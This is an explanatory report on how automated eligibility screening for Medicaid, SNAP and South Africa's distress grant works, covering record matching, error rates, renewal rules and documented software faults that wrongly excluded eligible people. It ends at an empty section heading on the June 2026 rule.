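# Automated Eligibility Screening for Medicaid and Other Means-Tested Benefits, and How It Can Exclude the Poor

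## What means-tested benefits are and what gets automated

A means-tested benefit is a public benefit open only to people whose income, and sometimes assets, fall below a limit. The agencies that run these benefits have to check whether each applicant is below the limit, and periodically recheck everyone already receiving the benefit. Software now does much of this work, a practice called automated eligibility screening. Some software applies the legal income limits to each case, and some compares what people report with records held elsewhere. Agencies have also begun to use statistical models that learn from past cases, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that can read a scanned payslip.

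People also go without benefits for reasons other than software. The law may exclude them, or they may qualify and then lose the benefit because of paperwork. People debating automation often confuse these causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the programmes. The main American examples are Medicaid, which pays for health care, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays for food.

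### Who qualifies for Medicaid and SNAP

Medicaid is the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. States run it under federal rules, overseen by the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), and both levels of government fund it. CMS's *April 2026* (2026), a monthly statistical snapshot, counts 66.7 million people in Medicaid and 7.1 million in the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children whose families earn somewhat too much for Medicaid. KFF's *Medicaid 101*, a primer from a health policy research organisation, explains that Medicaid is an entitlement, which means that everyone who meets the requirements is guaranteed coverage. A wrong refusal therefore denies a person coverage they have a legal right to.

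The income limits are percentages of the federal poverty level (FPL), a dollar figure for each household size that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updates every year for inflation. The 2026 level is $15,960 for one person and $27,320 for three, with higher figures in Alaska and Hawaii (HHS, 2026). In Washington, D.C., and the 40 states that have taken up the Medicaid expansion of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, adults under 65 qualify with incomes up to 138% of the FPL. For a person living alone, that is about $22,025 a year, or $1,835 a month. Limits for children are much higher. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026) surveyed state officials for *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* and found a median limit of 255% in January 2026, or about $69,700 for a family of three.

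In the ten states without the expansion, the median income limit for parents is 40% of the FPL, about $10,900 for a family of three. Most of these states offer no Medicaid coverage to poor adults without dependent children unless they qualify on another ground, such as disability. The eligibility law leaves a healthy 40-year-old in Texas with no children and no income uninsured, and software that applied the law correctly would still deny that person coverage.

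For most applicants under 65, "income" means modified adjusted gross income (MAGI), a measure taken from tax rules. Older people and people with disabilities mostly qualify through other routes, many of which also limit assets. Because income limits differ for adults and children, some members of a family can qualify when others don't. In a typical expansion state, two parents and a child living on $50,000 a year are above the adult limit but below the median limit for children, so only the child qualifies.

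SNAP goes to households, meaning people who live together and normally buy and cook food together. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs it with state agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) reports an average of 42.4 million participants a month in fiscal year 2025. Households normally face three financial tests: gross income at or below 130% of the FPL, income after deductions for things like housing and child care at or below 100%, and savings under a cap. For a household of three, USDA's *SNAP* (2026) lists limits from October 2026 of $2,960 a month in gross income, $2,277 a month after deductions and $3,000 in savings. Households with an elderly or disabled member skip the gross income test and may have more savings. Most states also use an option that lets them raise the gross income limit to as much as 200% of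 the FPL and drop the savings test.

A household that qualifies for SNAP receives the maximum benefit for its size minus 30% of its net income, so three people with $400 of net income receive $808 − $120 = $688 a month. Medicaid software only has to decide whether someone is eligible, but SNAP software can enroll a family correctly and still give it too little. SNAP also has work rules, and Medicaid will have them too for expansion adults from January 2027, under the federal budget reconciliation law of July 2025.

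### Applying and renewing

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that applicants usually have to provide details of everyone in the household, an exhaustive list of income and expenses, and documents to prove them, and often have to complete an interview. According to CMS, states decided 66% of MAGI applications within a week in April 2026 and took longer than the 45-day regulatory standard on 7%.

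The state starts a renewal for someone it has already found eligible. The agency first checks the records available to it. If they show that the person still qualifies, it extends coverage without asking for anything, which is called an ex parte renewal. If the records don't settle the matter, the agency sends a form. If the form doesn't come back in time, or another step is left incomplete, coverage ends. Losing coverage this way, without being found ineligible, is called procedural disenrolment.

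Someone who never answers a renewal letter therefore loses insurance they had, while never applying leaves a person's coverage unchanged. Of the 5.8 million people due for renewal in April 2026, states renewed 47% ex parte and 22% from a form. They disenrolled 20%, most of them for procedural reasons (15% of everyone due). The remaining 12% were still pending at month's end. Some of the people disenrolled for procedural reasons had surely found other insurance or earned too much to qualify. Others still qualified, but the monthly figures don't show how many were in each group.

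Much of this last step is automatic. Brooks and colleagues found that 44 states have systems that close a case on or soon after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived. A case can also close while the family's form is waiting to be processed, and 38 states now flag incoming documents from any source to prevent that. Starting in January 2027, the 2025 reconciliation law requires adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to renew every six months instead of every year, so this step will happen more often.

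### The kinds of software

A handful of states operate their own Medicaid eligibility systems. Most states hire contractors to build and run them, and Deloitte dominates the business (Liss and Pradhan 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*). Half the states use one system for both MAGI Medicaid and SNAP. These systems contain several quite different kinds of computer program, and it matters a good deal which one caused a given error.

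**Coded legal rules** are the oldest and most important kind. Programmers translate the eligibility law into explicit conditions. For example, if the household size is one, the applicant is an adult under 65, and yearly income is at most $22,025, then the income test is met. *The Shape of Eligibility Systems*, a guide from the U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology unit, calls the component that evaluates these conditions the rules engine. It returns "Eligible" or "Ineligible" at application, and may return "Ex Parte Renewal" or "Manual Renewal" at renewal. Its rules are not learned from data, and the same facts always produce the same answer.

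In Medicaid such rules can decide a case with no caseworker involved. A separate scheduled program, which the guide calls a "reaper job", checks only whether people have answered a request within the time allowed, and ends coverage for those who have not. The rules engine itself never disenrols anyone. SNAP leaves more of the decision to public employees, who are responsible for the result even though coded rules do the arithmetic. USDA guidance cites federal law requiring state employees hired through a merit system to conduct the interviews and determine eligibility and benefit levels.

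Errors in coded rules tend to come from the databases and filters used alongside the text of the law. The U.S. Digital Service found databases that store eligibility for the household as a whole, so they cannot record that the child in the family above is eligible and the parents are not. It also found filters that remove people from automatic renewal before the rules engine checks their eligibility. These filters often remove a great many people to prevent a few hypothetical improper renewals. An old, unanswered request for information could block a whole household from automatic renewal even when the request no longer mattered. Everyone removed has to go through the form and risks procedural disenrolment.

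**Record matching** supplies the facts to which the eligibility rules apply. The system sends a person's name and Social Security number to other databases, then compares the results with what the person reported or uses them in place of a report. Fifteen states, for example, enrol or renew people in Medicaid using an income figure that SNAP has already verified. A match is formally only evidence for applying the rules, but in practice it can decide whether someone has coverage. From January 2028, states must check their Medicaid rolls against the federal file of deaths every quarter, and they may treat a match as fact without trying to contact the person. If the enrollee is alive, the state must restore coverage.

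A **classifier** is a statistical model that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. The outcome it learns to predict, such as "receives Medicaid", is its label. Many classifiers produce a **score**, such as the estimated probability that a case contains an error. Other scores estimate an amount. For example, a proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits when nobody can check its income. Its designers usually derive the weight of each trait from a survey that recorded both the traits and what households earned or spent. An agency can use a score to rank cases for a caseworker's attention, or it can set a cut-off and act on it automatically, so that the score determines the decision. Because the same model can be used either way, a description of the model alone doesn't show how much power it has.

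**Language models that read documents** are the newest kind. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who consider these models good at extracting specific facts from messy text, such as a scanned payslip or a clinician's handwritten notes, and at flagging uncertain cases for a person to review. The model's output is then advisory, but a misreading can still decide a case if nobody checks the document. For example, if the model reads an $800 payslip for two weeks as covering one, monthly income comes out at about $3,470 instead of $1,730. The coded rule, correctly applied to the wrong figure, then refuses a single adult whose real income is under the limit.

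Most Medicaid decisions rest on the first two kinds, coded rules and record matching. The consultancy McKinsey, quoted by Digital Government Hub, defines the systems that states use for Medicaid and other programmes as having automated rules and a case management system at their core. In the state survey, Brooks and colleagues counted 15 states that use AI somewhere in eligibility and enrolment work, five of them to review documents and extract information and one to improve data matching. The other uses were mostly clerical, such as finding policy text for caseworkers or transcribing notes. None of the states used a learned model to determine whether an applicant is eligible. This may change quickly, since by September 2026 six agencies had committed to AI tools for the new work rules and 21 more were considering them.

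Federal guidance for SNAP makes much the same distinction. USDA separates "rule-based, non-discretionary logic" from artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. According to APHSA (2024), the association of state human services agencies, the 2024 version of the guidance required states to get federal approval for any use of AI, as a waiver or demonstration project, but let them introduce some rule-based automation under the less demanding procedure for major changes.

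### Four outcomes and two error rates

A yes-or-no decision about a person can turn out in four ways, whatever software is involved. The numbers below are invented and describe a system that screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are legally eligible.

| | System grants | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eligible** | 60 (correct) | 40 (wrongful exclusion) | 100 |
| **Not eligible** | 10 (wrongful inclusion) | 890 (correct) | 900 |
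| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Wrongful exclusion means denying or ending benefits for someone who is legally eligible. The wrongful exclusion rate is the share of eligible people screened who are refused, here 40/100, or 40%. The wrongful inclusion rate is the share of ineligible people screened who are granted the benefit, here 10/900, or about 1%.

This system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 95%, and yet it turns away two in five of the people the benefit exists for. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of people screened who are eligible, *E* the wrongful exclusion rate and *I* the wrongful inclusion rate, then

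accuracy = 1 − *p* × *E* − (1 − *p*) × *I*.

When *p* is small, *E* has little effect on accuracy. A program that refused everybody would be 90% accurate on these 1,000 people. Accuracy can even fall while the system gets better for the poor. If the agency approves more of the doubtful cases, it might refuse only 10 eligible people but approve 80 ineligible ones. Wrongful exclusion would then fall from 40% to 10%, and accuracy from 95% to 91%. Which setting is better depends on how bad each error is, which accuracy doesn't measure. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states using predictive tools will have to make this choice, weighing wrongful disenrolments against the risk of federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people on the rolls.

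Most people are probably still eligible at renewal, so *p* is large and overall accuracy follows the exclusion rate more closely. A small group can still have a high exclusion rate when both overall figures look good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people up for renewal are eligible, and 50 of those 900 have irregular earnings. If the system wrongly drops 25 of the 50 and makes no other mistake, it is 97.5% accurate and its overall exclusion rate is under 3%, but the rate for eligible people with irregular earnings is 50%. Even a low error rate can affect many people, since one percentage point of the 5.8 million renewals due in April 2026 is 58,000 people.

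Such a table leaves out eligible people who never apply. Take-up includes them, because it is the share of all eligible people who receive a benefit. If 100 people in a town qualify, 80 apply and the system wrongly refuses 8 of them, the wrongful exclusion rate among applicants is 10%, while take-up is 72%. Fixing the software would raise take-up to 80%. The remaining gap is due to information, forms, travel and stigma. Economists disagree about whom these hurdles keep out. In the theory Wu and Meyer set out, they may mainly deter people who need the benefit less and whose time is worth more, or they may keep out the neediest, who find complicated forms hardest.

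Procedural disenrolments are hard to place in the table because the state has ended coverage without establishing which row the person belongs in. People who were still eligible count as wrongful exclusions in the sense used here, even if all the software worked as intended. Official error statistics do little to identify them. KFF puts Medicaid's improper payment rate at about 6% in 2025, with 77% of improper payments due to insufficient information or missing administrative steps. That rate measures payments that did not meet the programme's requirements, so it leaves out people who were wrongly turned away, because the state makes no payments for them.

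## How records are used to check income and renew Medicaid

Every Medicaid renewal begins with an attempt to renew the person's coverage ex parte, using records alone. This is more likely to succeed for someone with one steady employer, whose wages are well documented. Income records are patchy or missing for people who drive for a delivery app, clean houses for cash or have no income, so they are more likely to be mailed a renewal form. Software faults also cause some people to be sent the form or to lose coverage outright.

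### An ex parte renewal, step by step

CMS's *Basic Requirements for Conducting Ex Parte Renewals of Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility* (2024), a bulletin to the states, sets out the federal rules. Each month the eligibility system lists everyone whose coverage period is about to end. Many states start 60 to 90 days before coverage ends, which leaves time for a form if one is needed. States must attempt an ex parte renewal for everyone on the list, including people whose type of income isn't covered by any database.

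The system then gathers information from the person's case file and outside databases. A state may reuse facts in the file that never change, such as a date of birth, and income that rarely changes, such as a fixed pension. It may also reuse a changeable figure that it checked recently. CMS considers six months reasonably recent, though states can set their own period.

Next the system adds up the income it has found and compares the total with the limit. CMS gives the example of Jacob, a single adult who earned $450 a month at his last renewal. This time the state's wage records show $500 a month, and the unemployment office has no record of paying him. His total is below the example's limit of $1,669, so the state must renew his coverage if nothing else about his eligibility has changed. The state can't ask him to explain the difference in pay. It can't ask about a change of employer either,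 because eligibility doesn't depend on who someone works for.

States need to be more careful when a search finds no record. If the unemployment office has no record of someone, the state can conclude that the person isn't drawing unemployment benefit. But a missing tax record shows only that the person didn't file a return, so the state can't treat it as proof of no income.

If the records show that a person still qualifies, the state sends a notice that coverage will continue. The notice lists the information the state relied on, and the person must tell the state if any of it is wrong. If the records are missing or point to income above the limit, the state sends a form instead. For people under the MAGI rules, the state fills in the details it already has and gives them at least 30 days to return the form.

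A state may not end or reduce anyone's coverage based on an ex parte check alone. An unfavourable match leads only to a request for information, and whether the person keeps their coverage depends on what happens to that request. This makes the causes of exclusion hard to separate afterwards. If an out-of-date wage record triggers a form and the form is lost, the state counts a procedural disenrolment, and the count doesn't show that an old record prompted the form.

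### What counts as income, and whose

MAGI starts from the adjusted gross income on a federal tax return and adds back a few untaxed items, mainly Social Security benefits. Because it follows tax rules, it leaves out gifts, loans and child support that a person receives. For self-employed people, it counts profit rather than revenue. A driver who collects $2,000 in a month and spends $600 on fuel and other business costs has an income of $1,400.

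Medicaid also uses tax rules to define a household. A tax filer's household includes the filer, a spouse living with them and the dependents they claim. A dependent usually has the same household as the person claiming them. For people who neither file nor appear on anyone else's return, the state counts the spouse and children they live with. Two friends who share a flat and cook together are therefore two Medicaid households, although SNAP would normally treat them as one. A child's earnings generally count only if they are high enough to require a tax return.

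The Affordable Care Act sets the income limit for expansion adults at 133% of the FPL but disregards income equal to another 5% of the FPL, so people usually quote the limit as 138%. The $1,669 in Jacob's case is below the current limit because CMS's examples use 133% and the 2024 poverty level.

Eligibility can depend on the period over which a state counts income as well as on the amount. The state uses a new applicant's current monthly income, but for people already enrolled it may instead use projected income for the rest of the calendar year. States may also account for reasonably predictable changes in income, such as those from seasonal work.

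In another of CMS's examples, 15-year-old Isabella is in CHIP and her parents' wages rise and fall with the seasons. The income limit for her household of three is $5,681 a month. Quarterly wage records put the family's income at $6,000 a month, but the parents' state tax return shows $58,260 for the year, or $4,855 a month. A state that uses the tax figure for workers with predictable seasonal income renews Isabella's coverage without contacting anyone, while a state that uses the wage figure sends her family a form.

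### What the records cover and whom they miss

Most states check income against several sources. *Ex Parte Explained*, a primer from the National Association of Medicaid Directors, describes a common order. The system often checks the state's own wage records first, then federal tax and Social Security data, and finally commercial payroll data. States reach the federal sources through the Federal Data Services Hub, a single connection that opened in 2013. SNAP case files can supplement or replace these checks.

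| Source | What it covers | How old it is | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State quarterly wages | Wages that employers report to the state | Usually three to six months | Gig workers, the self-employed, people earning cash off the books |
| Federal tax data | Wages, self-employment profit, other taxable income and family size | As old as the latest return | People who don't file, and anyone whose income has changed since |
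| Commercial payroll data | Pay from employers that share their payroll records | Updated every pay period | Employees of other firms, gig workers, the self-employed |
| SNAP case files | Income the SNAP agency has on file, which can include self-employment | As old as the last SNAP review or update | Everyone who isn't on SNAP |

None of these sources is both current and complete. Payroll data are the most current, but they cover only regular employees of participating firms, and states have to pay for them. Tax data are the broadest, but in December 2026 the latest return available is still the one for 2025, which describes income that is one to two years old. Tax data are also the main electronic record of self-employment, but CMS acknowledges that many states struggle to use them for this because of strict access conditions.

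Quarterly wage records can be half a year out of date, but CMS's *Financial Eligibility Verification Requirements and Flexibilities* (2024), a companion bulletin, forbids states to reject them merely because of their age. Otherwise, a state could declare its records too old and demand payslips from everyone, which for most people would be more trouble than having the state use an old record. However, the rule also means that old figures are still used for people whose earnings have since fallen.

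When two sources disagree, the outcome depends on whether the state has ranked them. In a state without a ranking, one figure above the limit is enough to trigger questions, whatever the other sources show. A state with a ranking can use the source it trusts most and ignore the rest. CMS's *Verification of Financial Eligibility for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program* (2024), a slide deck for state officials, gives the example of Harry, who applies with a stated income of $1,500 a month. Wage records also show $1,500, but state tax data show $1,700, which is over the $1,669 limit. His state ranks wages first because they are more recent, so it accepts his figure. In another example, Isabella's state ranks tax data first because they even out seasonal changes in income. Both rankings are legal, and they help different groups of people.

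### When stated income and the records disagree

A person applying for Medicaid gives the state a fresh statement of income, which the state doesn't have at an ex parte renewal. The state compares that statement with the records under a rule called reasonable compatibility. If both figures are at or below the limit, the state must generally accept that the person meets the income test, even if one figure is $300 and the other $1,500.

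The difficult case is a stated income below the limit and a recorded income above it. States may allow some tolerance here, either a fixed sum or a percentage. If *S* is stated income, *R* the recorded income, *L* the limit and *t* the tolerance in dollars, the applicant passes without further proof when

*S* ≤ *L*, and either *R* ≤ *L* or *R* − *S* ≤ *t*.

In CMS's example, the tolerance is 10% of stated income and the income limit is $1,669. An applicant states $1,660 and the records show $1,700. The $40 difference is within the $166 tolerance, so the state approves the application. With no tolerance, the applicant would have to explain or document the difference.

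If an applicant fails this test, the state must ask for either a reasonable explanation or documents before refusing them, and it can choose which. Many states let applicants explain by ticking a box on the form, for example to report a lost job or reduced hours. This box matters a great deal to people with uneven pay, as an invented case shows.

Dana lives alone in an expansion state, where the 2026 Medicaid income limit for a single adult is about $1,835 a month. From January to March she packs boxes in a warehouse for $2,200 a month. For the rest of the year she drives for a delivery app and clears about $1,400 a month after expenses, though the amount varies. She applies for Medicaid in June, a slow month in which she clears $1,300.

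Her current monthly income is more than $500 below the limit, so she is eligible. But the newest wage records cover January to March and show $2,200 a month. They don't include her delivery earnings, because the app isn't her employer. Her stated and recorded incomes differ by $900, and a 10% tolerance allows only $130, so she fails the match.

Dana only has to tick a box saying she has stopped working at the warehouse if her state accepts explanations. But if the state requires documents, she needs proof that the job ended, perhaps a letter from the warehouse, which may not send one promptly. If she can't produce the proof, the state can refuse her even though she qualifies.

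Other records could have spared her the trouble. If the warehouse takes part in a commercial payroll database, the data would show that her pay there stopped in March. If she worked the same pattern last year, her tax return shows three months at $2,200 and nine at $1,400, for a total of $19,200. That averages $1,600 a month, which is under the limit. A state that ranks tax data above wage data could verify her income without asking her for anything.

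Renewal is harder for Dana in one respect. Suppose a year later she is enrolled in a state that allows for predictable seasonal changes, so her average of $1,600 keeps her eligible through the winter. The state starts her renewal in June and again finds $2,200 a month in the wage records. She hasn't made a new statement, so neither reasonable compatibility nor the tolerance applies. The system compares $2,200 with the $1,835 limit and sends her a form. If she doesn't return it, she loses her insurance in a month when she may be earning $1,300.

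The tolerance can apply again once she returns the form, but CMS expects this to be uncommon. By then the state has usually also asked for documents, and it decides the case on those.

### Who passes and who gets a form

If a cashier earns $1,500 every month, a five-month-old wage record still shows her current income. For Dana, the result depends on which three months are in the file. If she earned more in that quarter than she does now, the record overstates her income. People whose income moves above and below the limit are the most likely to get a wrong result, and a better computer program can't do much for them if its data is old.

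People with a fixed pension or Social Security also pass the income check easily, because the state can take the amount in their case file and add a cost-of-living increase. So do some people on SNAP, because a SNAP agency has already established their income, including kinds that no wage database covers. The 15 states that accept SNAP's income figure for Medicaid can compare it directly with the Medicaid limit, even though the two programmes count households differently.

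Self-employed people have fewer ways to be renewed without filling out a form. If a person has never reported self-employment, CMS tells states to assume that the person is still not self-employed. If the case file shows self-employment and the state has no usable tax or SNAP data, it generally has to send a form. But when wages appear for someone who used to be self-employed, the state may assume that the new job replaced the old work.

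A lack of income is hard to verify because the databases return nothing, and an empty result is weak evidence. States may then accept an applicant's statement of zero income or ask how the person meets basic needs. Brooks and colleagues found that half of states had adopted an option to renew people who report no income when the data sources show none. Fifteen states renew people who reported income under 100% of the FPL if no data conflict with that. Elsewhere, the poorest enrollees may have to document that they have no income. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, points out that this is especially hard for people who have no bank account or have just lost a job.

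Having another benefit on file helps only if the software uses that record. The National Health Law Program reports that Pennsylvania for a time sent everyone who had both Medicaid and SNAP to a caseworker for manual renewal, even though the state had already checked their income.

Record checks can also lead people to lose Medicaid between renewals. Brooks and colleagues counted 14 states that check income databases periodically during the year, most often every quarter. Only five of them give people 30 days or more to respond when a check suggests they no longer qualify. A shop worker who takes extra shifts before Christmas can get a demand for proof of income in the spring, after the extra pay has stopped. Many states also use updates from SNAP, and if these show that someone is ineligible, the state may end their Medicaid with as little as ten days' notice. But in 24 states, SNAP data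 that confirm a person's eligibility can start a new 12-month coverage period without the person filling out a form.

### How often the records are enough

During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled in Medicaid without annual renewals. From April 2023 they had to recheck everyone, a process known as the unwinding. The National Association of Medicaid Directors says the national ex parte rate rose from about 30% at the start of the unwinding to over 55% by the end, and credits investment in data connections and automation. States also had temporary federal permission to use simpler methods, such as accepting income data from SNAP, and many have kept them.

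The most recent national figure, CMS's 47% for April 2026, is lower, but its total includes renewals still pending at the end of the month. Among completed renewals, the ex parte share was about 53%. This suggests the gains made during the unwinding have roughly held, though the association doesn't give the denominator for its own figure.

Ex parte renewal rates vary widely between states. StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems*, a 2026 report from a news site on state government technology, gives a range from under 25% to over 75%. Arizona reported 82% in 2024. Texas was at 2.9% early in the unwinding, according to a complaint by three advocacy groups, when the national average was 32%. More of that gap must come from how Texas uses its data and software, since it is hard to believe that Texans' incomes are so much less regular than everyone else's.

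Danny Mintz of Code for America, a non-profit that analysed benefit systems in five states, told StateScoop that much depends on how well a state has connected its data and on what workers do with cases the system can't finish. Caseworkers in Minnesota spent an estimated 70 minutes on each renewal before changes that included partly automatic case selection and automated notices cut that to 11 minutes.

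Automation is less common for new applications than for renewals. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025) reports that close to half of states either couldn't decide applications automatically within 24 hours or did so for fewer than one in ten.

A high ex parte rate spares people paperwork, but it doesn't mean the decisions are right. A state could raise its rate by relying on weak data and renewing some people who no longer qualify. The National Association of Medicaid Directors says the link between automation and accuracy needs more research. For an eligible person, though, each renewal completed from existing records is one fewer chance to lose coverage over a form. That will matter more from January 2027, when expansion adults move to six-month renewals and states must also start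 checking work requirements. CMS has given all states until December 31, 2026, to comply with the existing renewal rules.

### When the software is at fault

In all the cases so far, the software could be working as designed. In 2023, during the unwinding, it emerged that many systems had been deciding ex parte renewals for whole households, although federal rules require a separate decision for each person.

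In the earlier example of two parents and a child living on $50,000 a year, only the child qualifies. The records are enough to renew the child without a form, and only the parents need one. A faulty system held up the child's renewal too, because the household had not passed as a whole. If the family didn't return the form, the child lost coverage along with the parents. According to CMS's slides on the renewal rules, a state may not demand a form for household members whose eligibility it can already confirm, or disenrol them because somebody else's form is missing.

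*Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), which the technology policy group Upturn filed with two other advocacy organisations, counts 13 states whose Deloitte-built systems broke the rule, and at least 300,000 people affected in them. The count is partial because several of the 13 states gave no estimate and states with other vendors are left out. Children probably made up a large share of those affected, because their higher income limits cause the errors in the household test. The law protected these children and their families had done nothing wrong, so the software was the cause of their exclusion, even though a missing form triggered it.

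Most of the complaint concerns Texas, where Deloitte developed and maintains the eligibility system, TIERS. Upturn and its partners allege that TIERS wrongly ended coverage for newborns, who are entitled to 12 months of Medicaid even if the family's income changes. State employees cited in the complaint estimated that more than 5,800 pregnant women were denied coverage and missed their full two months of postpartum care, and that about 24,000 children lost coverage when they should have moved to CHIP. In May 2023, around 68,000 people lost coverage by mistake and didn't get it back until August 5. Staff listed more than 20 active system problems and wrote that the list seemed to grow weekly.

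The complaint also describes how faults in TIERS can combine. TIERS rarely renews anyone ex parte, so nearly everybody gets a form. If the form isn't back within 30 days, the system denies coverage without any action by a caseworker. Enrollees say that TIERS doesn't reliably register documents they have sent. Together, these faults can cause eligible people who did everything right to lose coverage for procedural reasons. Advocates in Kentucky reported a similar fault in that state's Deloitte system and estimated that it affected thousands of people a month. For several months, Delaware's system sent notices that gave people about two weeks to return a form instead of 30 days.

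These are allegations from groups that wanted a federal investigation, although many of the Texas figures come from the state's own workers. The allegations also don't show how much of the 2.9% ex parte rate is due to the code. The state decides which databases to use and how to rank them, and the programming details aren't public. Deloitte says the states own these systems and direct how they operate.

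Michigan's system, Bridges, also comes from Deloitte but has a different kind of fault. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a July 2026 investigation by KFF Health News, describes the case of Marie Noon, a 48-year-old with a rare inflammatory disease. She applied in August 2025 for a Medicaid programme for disabled people who work. The state should count only half the earnings of some applicants with disabilities, so $3,000 in wages counts as $1,500. According to her lawyer, Bridges didn't register that Noon was disabled, even though the state already had the information. It used the ordinary formula and found that she earned too much. She paid for her medicines out of pocket until the state approved her in January 2026.

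Medicaid has many routes to eligibility, each with its own rules, and a state must consider all of them before it ends someone's coverage. If one fact is missing, such as a disability, the system can apply the wrong route's rules correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Checking wages more carefully would not have helped Noon, because her income wasn't the problem.

The order in which the software tries the routes can also affect which coverage people get. In 2024 mental health advocates told Michigan officials that people who had long had full Medicaid because of a disability were being put in Plan First, which covers only family planning and related services. Since January 2025 Bridges has had to evaluate every other option before it can approve Plan First. The state says it made the change to address advocates' concerns and "not to correct system errors". Texas confirmed that in 2023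 it wrongly enrolled Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome, in a similar limited programme, but it disputes her family's account that she lost Medicaid coverage. People in this position may not be counted as uninsured, because on paper they still have a form of Medicaid.

Documented cases show that the Michigan error happens, but it is unclear how often. Noon's lawyer hears of perhaps two or three denials a month from the programme for disabled workers. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% in about four years, which an advocate called unusual. The state attributes the fall to several causes, including post-pandemic renewals. Deloitte says it found no anomalies causing routine denials of disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no systemic problem.

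### South Africa's bank-account check

American systems start from a legal definition of income and search for records that fit it. South Africa uses a cruder test for its Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment for working-age adults in poverty that began during the pandemic. Applicants qualify if their "means" are below R624 a month, about $33. An automated system checks their bank accounts and counts any money that comes in.

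Baduza, Howson and colleagues (2025), in *The pitfalls of poverty targeting*, surveyed 900 people living in poverty and interviewed 58 of them. Respondents described losing the grant because of money paid into their accounts. One had borrowed from a moneylender to buy food for Christmas. Another let her mother use the account to receive payments for sewing, and a third had received money from a sister to travel to a job interview. Suppose someone earns R300 in a month and borrows R400 for food. The check counts the loan as income and refuses the grant because the R700 total is too high. If the money then moves to a relative in the same home, the system can count it twice.

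MAGI would leave out the loan and the gift. It would also leave out child support, which the South African check counts. The researchers think counting child support may be why women ran a higher risk of wrongful rejection than men.

In the researchers' survey, an average of 75.9% of respondents qualified for the grant each month, and 89.7% of those who qualified went unpaid. The researchers recruited only people who had missed the grant in at least one month, so the 89.7% figure is not a national exclusion rate. It also includes grants that the state approved but failed to pay, which made up nearly half of approved grants in the survey period. The figures on the means test itself are more telling. Over 70% of rejections were attributed to the means test, and the researchers judged about 76% of those rejected on that ground to be eligible. They relied on self-reported income, which some respondents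 may have understated.

Limited funding, as well as software, keeps people from getting the grant. An estimated 17 to 18 million people qualify, but the budget covers only about 8.5 million, so even a perfect test would have left millions without it. Yet the official reason for every rejection was ineligibility, never lack of funds, and applicants were told that they were not poor enough.

The South African applicants had little chance to correct the mistake. A Medicaid enrollee whose records look wrong gets a form, which causes trouble but also gives them a chance to explain. South African applicants can appeal, but the appeal only repeats the bank check, and they can't submit new information, such as proof that a deposit was a loan. Most of those surveyed had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% had ever won.

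## How work rules and exemptions are checked by computer

From January 1, 2027, the 2025 reconciliation law will require many adults on Medicaid to spend at least 80 hours a month on work or certain other activities, unless they are exempt. They will still have to pass an income test. As with income, the state must check its records before it asks the person. A regular job shows up in wage data, but no state database lists the hours someone spends looking after a disabled parent.

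### What the law requires

The rules apply to people aged 19 to 64 in the Medicaid expansion group, and to similar adults in a few states that cover them under special federal permission. They apply in 44 states, counting Washington, D.C., according to KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements*, and affect roughly 18.5 million enrollees, according to Whitehead's *Final Rules for Medicaid Work Requirements Are Out* (2026).

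People can comply through 80 hours a month of paid work, community service or a work programme, or a mix of these with education. They can also comply by being enrolled at least half-time in an educational programme or by earning enough money, whatever their hours. ANCOR's *Toplines Analysis* (2026), from an association of disability service providers, gives the earnings threshold as 80 times the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or $580 a month. Someone paid $15 an hour reaches it after about 39 hours.

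The law exempts many groups from the work rules, including people who are pregnant or recently gave birth, American Indians, veterans with a total disability rating, former foster youth up to age 26, and people in prison. It also exempts parents and other caregivers of a disabled person or of a child up to about 13, and people who already meet SNAP's work rules (National Council for Mental Wellbeing (2026)). Another exemption covers people who are "medically frail", and states have had more trouble with this category than with any other.

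States must check all this when someone applies and again at every renewal. At the same time, renewals for expansion adults move from once a year to every six months, including for people already enrolled. America's Essential Hospitals' *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations* gives the example of a person whose 12 months of coverage began on November 1, 2026. Their coverage period now ends on April 30, 2027, instead of October 31. More renewals give eligible people more chances to lose coverage over a missed form. If 5% of them lose it this way at each renewal, 5% lose coverage in a year with one renewal and almost 10% in a year with two.

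States can make the test harder by checking more months. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, surveyed officials in 43 of the affected states between January and March 2026. Most states planned to check one month at both application and renewal. Idaho and Indiana will look back three months at application. Indiana and New Hampshire will also check quarterly that enrollees have met the requirement every month.

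The number of months a test covers matters most to people with unsteady hours. If a waiter reaches the threshold in nine months out of ten, and each month is independent, he passes a test of one set month 90% of the time, a three-month test 73% (0.9³) and a six-month test 53% (0.9⁶). In practice bad months tend to come together, so his chances fall less steeply. Workers with unsteady hours are common. *One in five employed Medicaid enrollees at risk* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a JAMA Health Forum study, which found that a fifth of enrollees with jobs could lose coverage because of reporting requirements or because their hours run short or fluctuate.

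### The June 2026 rule and the November delay

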